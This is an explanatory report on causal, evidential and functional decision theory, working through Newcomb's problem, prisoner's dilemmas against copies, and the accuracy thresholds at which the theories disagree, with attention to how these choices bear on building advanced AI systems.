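# What Could Go Wrong if an Advanced AI Used a Flawed Decision Theory

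## The rival decision theories and the cases that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. A decision theory is a particular rule for making that choice based on the agent's beliefs and goals. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed several such rules. In ordinary life it hardly matters which one a person follows, since they all recommend, for example, carrying an umbrella when rain is likely. They recommend different choices in a narrower class of situations, where someone else can predict what the agent will do or where a copy of the agent faces the same choice.

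These situations are rare for people but may be less rare for software, because anyone who has a program can run it beforehand to see what it does, and a company can run many instances of one system at once. That is one reason an old philosophical dispute became a topic in AI safety. An advanced AI might have exactly the goals its developers intended and still pay a blackmailer, or miss a bargain that both sides wanted, because it followed a bad decision rule. This would be a different fault from value misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers or humanity would not want. People disagree about how serious the fault would be.

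### Three ways of computing expected utility

An outcome's utility is how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. An agent that maximises expected utility performs the act with the highest average.

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

In this formula, a is an act, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, P(o if a) is its probability if the agent does a, and Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes. All three main theories use this formula. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents them as rival interpretations of the word "if".

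Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes "if" to mean ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o)

The bar means "given", and x is what the agent has observed so far. P(o | a, x) is the probability she would assign to outcome o on learning that she has observed x and is doing a. In effect, she chooses the act that would be the best news. The probability of o given a is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a, so the formula is undefined for an act she is certain she will not perform, because it would require dividing by zero.

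Causal decision theory (CDT) grew out of the complaint that good news is the wrong thing to aim at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the repair in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out in public. The agent, as Gibbard and Harper describe her, asks of each act what would happen if she performed it. A common modern notation is:

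CDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the "do" operator. P(o | do(a), x) is the probability of o given x in a model where an outside intervention sets the act to a. The act's effects change accordingly, and everything else keeps the probability it already had. To apply the formula, an agent needs both her probabilities P and a causal graph, usually written G, which maps what causes what.

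Older versions of CDT use different formulas. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the probability of the sentence "if I were to do a, o would happen". Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), uses Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The theory is causal because the weight P(K) is the same for every act. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the two formulas agree under a few assumptions, chiefly that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would bring.

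Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states EDT and CDT formally using the structural equations that statisticians use to study cause and effect. His EDT agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; m), and his CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a); m). E is an average over a population of agents, A is the act, U is the resulting utility, and U(a) is the utility that would result if an intervention set the act to a. The letter m stands for the agent's own model of the world, which Sjölander separates from the world itself. This separation is useful because an agent can follow a sound rule on a false model, and the resulting loss is then evidence against the model.

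Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, define it like this:

FDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P, her graph G and her observations x. A CDT agent imagines her body doing something different, while an FDT agent imagines the procedure returning a different answer everywhere that anyone runs it or accurately models it. The formula refers to itself, which looks circular, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent needs only a variable for the output and can work with it before she knows its value.

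Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but if the sum were different, both displays would change. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and repainting one would not change the other. EDT agents take both kinds of link into account, CDT agents ignore both, and FDT agents consider only subjunctive dependence.

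Pearl gave a detailed account of how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has given a comparable account for the wider graph that FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. The worked cases below take the graph as given.

The three formulas give the same number when an act causes everything correlated with it. They can differ only in Newcomb-like problems, where the act is evidence about something it does not cause.

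### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), and the many replies became known as "Newcombmania", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor decided what to put in Box B, and in this version her predictions have been right 99% of the time. She put the million in if she expected the agent to take only Box B, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has since gone away. The agent knows all this and may take only Box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

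| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If an EDT agent learned that she takes only B, she would be 99% confident that B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 at this step, but their later calculation for FDT has the right figure.) If she learned that she takes both boxes, she would be 99% confident that B is empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box, unless she was already certain that she would take both. In that case she has no conditional probability for one-boxing and cannot calculate its value.

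A CDT agent starts from the fact that the money is already there or already absent. Call p the probability that B is full. Nothing she does now can move p, so she uses the same value in both sums:

One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p. If she thinks B is almost surely empty and sets p at 0.01, she expects $10,000 from taking B alone and $11,000 from taking both. If she sets p at 0.99, she expects $990,000 and $991,000. A CDT agent who understands herself and trusts the predictor will set p low and take both boxes, expecting to get $1,000.

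FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but for a different reason. The predictor made the forecast by modelling the agent's decision procedure, so the forecast depends on what that procedure outputs. In the same way, the answers on two calculators both depend on the sum they were given. When the agent imagines her procedure returning "take both", she also imagines the predictor's model returning it and the box being empty. She doesn't have to believe that her choice causes anything in the past.

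The CDT agent argues from dominance, meaning that one option is better whatever state the world is in. Everyone accepts that such arguments can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the fact that studying changes the probability of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the state of the world does not depend on the act, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of dependence matters. Causal theorists count only causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so the appeal to dominance restates CDT and gives no independent support for it.

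### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A copy can take the predictor's place. Two instances of one agent sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. The agent's own payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. The CDT agent cannot affect q, so cooperating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 and defecting is worth q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0.

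An EDT agent who knows that the other player is an exact copy treats her own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's. She expects both to cooperate, for a payoff of 1 each, or both to defect, for 0 each, so she cooperates. The FDT agent also cooperates, because both copies run the same procedure and she is asking what it should return. Newcomb's problem and the twin case therefore separate CDT from EDT and FDT, but they do not separate EDT from FDT.

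EDT and FDT can also disagree when the other party is an imperfect copy of the agent. If the other party matches the agent's choice nine times in ten, EDT gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for cooperating and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 for defecting, whatever the reason for the match. An FDT agent must first ask why they match, because it gives weight to shared reasoning but none to a coincidence in their track records.

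*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the two puzzles are the same problem. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines his thousand. Each can therefore take or leave the thousand but can do nothing to bring about the million. The million depends on the other prisoner's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction. But the obvious way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch, and Lewis allowed that the replica might be a pattern of bits in a computer. A fellow prisoner is a rougher replica, and on these payoffs the two views of rationality conflict even if the prisoners' choices match only slightly more often than chance. Lewis himself would take the thousand in both puzzles, however alike the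 prisoners were. He also thought that the equivalence keeps people from dismissing Newcomb's problem as too strange to bother with, because prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### Correlation without prediction

Cleanly distinguishing EDT from FDT requires a correlation that does not come from modelling the agent. The standard example is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000.

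If an EDT agent takes her own smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment, her expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. She therefore abstains, giving up a pleasure that could not have hurt her. The CDT agent smokes because her choice has no effect on whether she has the lesion. The FDT agent also smokes, because no tumour models her reasoning. Gallow notes in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that causal theorists call the EDT agent's policy "managing the news", meaning that she picks acts for the good news they bring even when those acts make the world worse.

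The smoking lesion example is weaker than it looks, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, and they recommend dropping it. If the agent can notice her own craving, the craving is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds none, so EDT permits her to smoke. The example also requires that the people around her decide differently from her and that she not know this. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

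In one case, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip her choice, after which she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. On her model, she would take the $100 only if a ray had struck, which would leave her $900 down, so EDT recommends the $1. Her expectation about her own behavior therefore leads her to keep making the bad choice. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

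### Updateless choice

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent cannot see into box B. In a variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

CDT and EDT now agree. The million is in plain sight, so taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Even the EDT agent has no use for good news about box B when she can see what is in it. An FDT agent takes one box. She evaluates the policy "on seeing two full boxes, take one", and works out what it is worth across everything that might have happened:

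Policy of taking one: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Policy of taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(The small terms cover cases where the predictor errs, or where the agent finds B empty and takes both boxes for $1,000.) This is updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before certain information arrived, even after it has arrived. In the CDT and EDT formulas, x is to the right of the bar, so the agent treats it as settled. In the FDT formula, x is inside the procedure's brackets, where it only determines which of the procedure's outputs she is choosing.

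The drawback is that the agent leaves behind $1,000 that she can see and gains nothing by leaving it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent inclined to take it finds the other box empty 99 times in 100. They add that CDT and EDT agents who knew about the problem in advance would both bind themselves to take one box. Updateless choice can also be separated from the rest of FDT. It determines the point from which an agent judges her policies, and an EDT agent who judged hers from before she saw the boxes would get the same two totals and take one box.

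| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | CDT from EDT and FDT |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate | CDT from EDT and FDT |
| Smoking lesion (no screening off) | smoke | abstain | smoke | EDT from CDT and FDT |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box | FDT from CDT and EDT |

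### What it means for an AI to have a decision theory

The agents in these puzzles follow a formula because the puzzle's author says they do. Someone who calls a real AI system "a CDT agent" might mean any of three things, and one can be true of the system without the others.

An AI's decision theory is easiest to see when it is written as explicit code. Some programs list the available actions, score each one and execute the highest, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that their formulas can be read as step-by-step procedures like this. A programmer can then find the theory in the scoring step. A planner that scores an action by what happened when the system took it before is conditioning on the act, roughly as an EDT agent does. One that simulates the action's effects while holding everyone else's behaviour constant works like a CDT agent. Nobody can yet write the scoring step for FDT in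 general, because there is no method for building its graph. Any real program would also have to approximate, since comparing all possible actions is not feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect approximate versions to keep the strengths and weaknesses of the ideal ones, but this is only a reasonable guess.

A large language model has no programmer-written step that applies a decision theory. Training adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs score well, and its decision theory, if the term applies, is a trained disposition that shows up as a pattern in its choices. The three theories recommend the same action in ordinary choices, so those choices cannot reveal the pattern, and training without Newcomb-like problems rewards all three theories equally. Such training leaves open what the model will do when it meets a Newcomb-like problem. It may take one box in a puzzle about money and defect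 against its own copy in a task about prices, in which case no single theory describes it.

A system also has an endorsed view, the theory it argues for when asked. A language model with enough philosophy in its training data can set out Lewis's case for taking the thousand in Newcomb's problem and Yudkowsky and Soares's case against, and then give a verdict. Researchers have begun to collect these verdicts. A verdict is evidence of how the model is disposed to choose, but researchers have to check how good that evidence is.

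People can endorse one decision theory and act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a causal theorist who grants that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the predictor will reward it, but still holds that the act of one-boxing is irrational. Such a person endorses CDT and takes one box. An AI system could do the reverse. Suppose a company builds a purchasing agent from a language model and a conventional price optimiser. When asked about the prisoner's dilemma, the language model recommends cooperating with a copy. In operation, though, the optimiser treats the other side's price as fixed and undercuts it. If the other side is a second instance of the same product, both undercut and both lose.

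Whether an AI's decision procedure, the process by which it actually reaches its choices, or its endorsed view matters depends on who is trying to predict what. Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has one variable for the decision theory an agent actually follows. That variable influences both the act and, through traces the predictor can measure, the prediction. For software, those traces might be the code or a record of test runs, and a predictor who has either is forecasting from the decision procedure. A predictor who can only question the system learns its endorsed view and must guess at the procedure. The endorsed view has its own effects when people act on the system's advice or when the system helps design its successor.

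## What makes a decision theory flawed

An obvious standard is that an AI's decision procedure is flawed if it leaves the AI with less of what it wants than some other procedure would. Philosophers have argued over this standard since the 1970s because it seems to favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists think is a mistake.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Spelled out, the taunt is an argument:

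1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up with $990,000 on average, and people who take both end up with $11,000.
2. Each of them knows this before choosing.
3. If one way of choosing foreseeably leaves people richer, the best explanation is that it is the more rational way to choose.
4. Therefore taking both boxes is irrational, and CDT, which recommends it, is mistaken.

Nobody disputes that one-boxers end up richer on average in Newcomb's problem, which follows from the predictor's 99% accuracy. The questionable step is the inference from being richer to being more rational. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells presents this step as an inference to the best explanation because a blunter version of the argument assumes its conclusion. The blunter version starts from the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. The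 expected return of one-boxing is the average among people who one-box, which is the quantity an EDT agent maximises, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept that premise.

Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Gibbard and Harper argued that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly", irrational people will be rich. In Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the two-boxers say that they never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose.

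Wells illustrates this with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but the million goes into the opaque box if an observer judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and collects $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and collects $1,000. Blue is far richer but could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done better. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and forecasts one-boxing when the scan shows a certain neural property. In his view, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have that property, much as Blue gets rich by having blue eyes.

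Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of comparison. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what she expects the agent to do, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, but no decision would give Green blue eyes. Both sides agree about how the money got into the box, but they disagree about whether the agent was lucky or deserves credit for it, and each side relies on its own decision theory to answer.

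Lewis wanted to show that even one-boxers must accept his reply, but he could not. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million when she expects the agent to make a choice that is irrational under EDT. Suppose taking one box is irrational under EDT. Then one-boxers find the million, so taking one box is excellent news and EDT recommends it, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if taking both is irrational under EDT. If neither choice is, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both is better news by $1,000, which makes taking one irrational under EDT. Since no such predictor is possible, a one-boxer can go on treating riches as a sign of rationality. Lewis called the result a standoff.

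A causal theorist can also keep a link between riches and rationality by changing which earnings are compared. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer proposes comparing what each choice would earn on the same series of boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, a habitual two-boxer averages $101,000, and would have averaged $100,000 by taking one box each time. A habitual one-boxer averages $900,000, and would have averaged $901,000 by taking both. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in each case. The test has trouble with another game, where $100 sits behind whichever of two doors the predictor expects the agent not to open. Whichever door she habitually opens, the other would have paid more, so neither choice passes the test.

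Wells goes further and turns the taunt against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying does not change the contents, so she should take it free and gain $1,000 on average. But a predictor, which we assume is never wrong, has forecast whether she will pay. A light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", and off if it holds the bill and the forecast is "pay". Otherwise a second coin sets it. If an EDT agent sees the light on, paying is a sure sign of the cheque and is worth $3,000, while taking the box free is worth about $2,667. If she sees it off, paying means an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box free is a sure sign of the $4,000 bill. She will therefore pay in both cases. Knowing this, she gives up $2,000 beforehand to avoid seeing the light, then takes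 the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both agents the same opportunities, so EDT's defenders cannot use the causalist excuse that the richer agent had better ones.

### Fair problems

Which decision theory does best depends on which situations count. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in almost every situation, but very well when a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that someone could also punish users of functional decision theory (FDT), and that an engineer would then be wise not to build an FDT agent. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes the same point using the example of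 a government that tortures people who believe in FDT. A commenter replied that one can invent such a world against any theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair, but a problem in which a predictor scans the agent's brain and fines her for following CDT does not.

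Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this definition includes at least one case that it should exclude. An experimenter keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories may not. They think the right comparison would test a CDT agent against a copy of a CDT agent, but they do not know how to make such substitutions in general.

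Schwarz objects that "depends" has no neutral meaning. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. FDT does better on a reading that Schwarz considers tailored to it. He also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse without anyone punishing them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and avoids that misery. A commenter answered that FDT still does better because it makes the agent more likely to exist. Schwarz replied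 that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which that was true.

Restricting the comparison to fair problems therefore cannot settle the argument between the theories. The restriction is also wrong for a developer, who loses money if other firms refuse to trade with any AI built on its design, whether or not the refusal is fair.

### Accepting a known loss

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), argues that FDT breaks a rule every decision theory should respect: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. His example has two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion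 cases, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so the agent's choice cannot influence anyone else. FDT still recommends taking Left.

In William MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must either take the Left box, where she can see a bomb that will kill her, or pay $100 to take the empty Right box. A nearly perfect predictor put the bomb in Left because a simulation of her chose Right. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory pay the $100. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) takes Left, because if her decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too and the box would be empty. MacAskill objects that she burns to death when she could have lived for $100. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint about a blackmail victim who follows FDT and refuses to pay $1 to escape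 ruin.

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski replied that the fair way to judge a choice is by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns which case she is in. A policy of taking Left saves the agent $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, so it is better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Demski compared the objection to that of a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and concludes that the bet was foolish.

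MacAskill raised a difficulty for judging choices by the agent's initial probabilities. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Her initial probabilities still seem to favor ordering avocado. Demski replied that we should use those probabilities to judge policies, and that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado". This reply is right about sandwiches, but it does not remove the oddity of the bomb case, where the best policy includes burning to death in a situation the agent can see she is in.

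Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. CDT has faced a similar charge. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case in which a CDT agent chooses a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Philosophers remain divided, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a leading philosophy journal, defends FDT.

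### The standard of choice and the procedure to build

Part of the dispute arises because people are evaluating different things. A decision theory can be a standard for judging whether an act was rational without being the procedure an agent should run. MacAskill illustrates this with chess. Checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. A causal theorist relies on this distinction when she cultivates a disposition to one-box while calling one-boxing irrational. MacAskill would have her apply CDT to habits and character as well as to acts.

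Schwarz treats which choice is rational and which agent to build as separate questions. He would build an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), cares what happens to others, and has a vengeful streak. It would cooperate with its copy because it cared about it, and blackmailers would leave it alone because it would rather ruin them than pay. Changing an agent's goals can therefore produce some of the behavior that supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) want from a new theory.

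The same distinction came up in a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum Q&A with Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One participant, who leaned towards CDT, argued that academic decision theorists were trying to work out what makes a choice rational, while AI safety researchers were trying to work out which algorithm to put in an AI. The participant wrote that whichever of CDT, EDT or updateless choice is correct, it will not typically be rational to build a two-boxing AI. Under CDT, for example, a developer should do whatever has the best effects, and building an agent that takes one box often has better effects than building one that takes both.

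Another participant, who favoured FDT, replied that what makes a decision good does not change when a machine makes it, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. On this view, researchers took up decision theory because the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT suggest that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, not because they feared someone would code CDT into an AI by mistake. The participant added that a theory is suspect if an agent following it would choose to rewrite her own procedure, as a CDT agent would. This reply is about what makes a choice rational, and it does not refute the practical claim, since people who disagree about whether two-boxing is rational can still agree not to build an AI that two-boxes.

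### A working definition

For an AI, then, a comparative definition is the most useful. In the rest of this report, a decision procedure is flawed if another available procedure would do better in the situations the AI will face, judged beforehand by the AI's goals or its developers'.

Judging a procedure beforehand means that bad luck does not count against it. It also removes much of the disagreement among the theories, because a causal theorist who chooses a procedure before the predictor examines it can see that her choice will affect the forecast. If the forecast was made before she chose, the theories may still disagree about which procedure is better.

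Whether a decision theory is flawed depends on whose goals it is judged by, which alternatives are available, and which situations the AI will meet. If an AI has goals that its developers would reject, a procedure that makes it a stronger bargainer is better by the AI's standard and may be worse by theirs. The available alternatives exclude ideal theories that nobody knows how to implement. A two-boxing procedure is not flawed if nobody ever predicts its choices, but each time it faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, it gets $979,000 less on average than one-boxing would.

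A procedure can also be flawed because it approximates a sound theory badly. MacAskill says that he relies on rough heuristics, as any real program must, because his brain could not handle the calculations for any of the three theories. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who consult the same theory can still choose differently, because they may model the problem differently or notice different evidence about each other.

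Suppose a developer builds an AI to cooperate with copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, as FDT and EDT agents would. The AI cannot inspect the other party, so it treats any system that writes in a similar style as a copy. Mutual cooperation earns 1, mutual defection earns 0, and cooperating with a defector earns −1. If a fraction r of those systems are copies and the rest defect, cooperating with all of them earns r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1 on average. Defecting against all of them earns 0, because the copies defect too. When r is below one half, this AI does worse than a CDT agent would. The fault is in its test for copies, and replacing the decision theory would not improve the test.

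## How accurate a prediction must be before the theories disagree

The worked cases so far mostly used a predictor who is right 99% of the time, or an exact copy. Real forecasters make more mistakes than that, and sceptics conclude that the choice between decision theories rarely matters in practice. Part of their argument is about noise. If a prediction is noisy enough, the agent's act tells her almost nothing about it, and then EDT, FDT and CDT all recommend the same act. (Sceptics also argue that an agent may know too much about herself for her act to tell her anything new, which is a separate argument.)

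This is clearly right in the extreme case. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin, the contents of Box B are unrelated to the agent's choice, and all three kinds of agent take both boxes. The important question is how much better than a coin toss the predictor must be before they disagree.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, M the prize that may be in the opaque box, and K the sure sum in the transparent one. On EDT's reckoning:

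One box: R × M

Both boxes: (1 − R) × M + K

Taking one box is better when R × M is larger than (1 − R) × M + K, which simplifies to:

R > 1/2 + K / (2M)

With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, the theories disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, people who take one box receive $510,000 on average, and people who take both receive $491,000. The CDT agent's comparison doesn't include the predictor's accuracy, so she takes both boxes regardless.

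Nozick presumed that the dispute would disappear if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, because everyone would then take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He says that many people would still take one box at 60%, and that anyone who follows EDT should, since taking one box then has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for both.

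The threshold is this low because the prize is a thousand times the sure sum. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 75%, where taking one box and taking both have the same expected value, $750,000. If it held $1,000,000, no predictor could be accurate enough. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor need not be much better than random to create a Newcomb-like problem. They mention employers judging whether their employees are trustworthy, and parents guessing what their children intend.

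The formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both, but a single figure for overall accuracy can hide a large difference between the two groups. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first encountered the problem, he thought that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by forecasting that for everybody. It would be right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer. Because the opaque box would always be empty, EDT would recommend taking both.

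EDT therefore recommends one box when the average of the two success rates exceeds 50.05%. Neal describes a predictor who is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, for an average of 55%. The expected payoff is then $200,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends one box even though it will be empty four times in five. Neal wonders whether people who call themselves evidential decision theorists would really take only one box in this case.

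### Imperfect copies

The same method works for the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The payoffs were 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Let m be the probability that the copy does whatever the agent does.

Cooperate: m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1

Defect: m × 0 + (1 − m) × 2 = 2 − 2m

Cooperating is better when 4m is greater than 3, so an EDT agent cooperates only if the copies match more than 75% of the time. Two instances of a program that match 70% of the time are far from independent, but at these payoffs both EDT and CDT agents defect.

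These payoffs arise when each player can give up 1 to give the other 2. The 1 corresponds to the sure sum in Newcomb's problem and the 2 to the prize, so the threshold is 1/2 + 1/(2 × 2), or 75%, the same as when the transparent box holds $500,000. The table shows how the threshold rises as the sacrifice grows relative to the gift.

| Sure sum in Newcomb's problem (prize $1,000,000) | Dilemma with the same ratio (payoffs in the order above) | Accuracy or match rate above which EDT and CDT disagree |
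|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000, 999, 0, −1 | 50.05% |
| $100,000 | 10, 9, 0, −1 | 55% |
| $500,000 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 75% |
| $800,000 | 1.25, 0.25, 0, −1 | 90% |

Some dilemmas do not have this pay-to-give structure, and for those the threshold depends on all four payoffs. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, C for mutual cooperation, D for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. EDT recommends cooperating when:

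m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (C − D))

If a betrayed cooperator loses 10 instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay at 2, 1 and 0, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92%. Two AI systems that could each ruin the other would need a much closer match before EDT recommended cooperation.

As with Newcomb's predictor, the match rate has to hold separately for cooperators and for defectors. If two unrelated programs each defect 95% of the time, they match in about 90% of cases, but neither program's choice is evidence about the other's.

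An agent's choice can be evidence about someone else's even if neither is a copy of the other. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can cooperate by leaving that payment in place, or cancel it and send $1,000 to herself instead. They have not discussed it, but they come from the same population, and Alice does not know how many people in it would cooperate. Her own cooperation would be evidence that people like her cooperate, so it would raise her estimate of the chance that Sue does. At these stakes, EDT recommends cooperating if cooperating would raise that estimate by more than 0.05 percentage points and cancelling would lower it by the same amount. Neal calculates that the estimate will shift enough unless Alice already has as much evidence as she would get from watching about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated.

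The sceptic is right that this kind of evidence is too weak when the stakes are smaller. Suppose Alice initially treats every rate of cooperation as equally likely. If she cooperates, she should put Sue's chance of cooperating at two thirds, and if she defects, at one third. Either way, Sue matches her with probability two thirds. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, EDT recommends cooperating only if that probability is above 75%, so Alice should defect according to EDT too.

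### Equally accurate predictions with different sources

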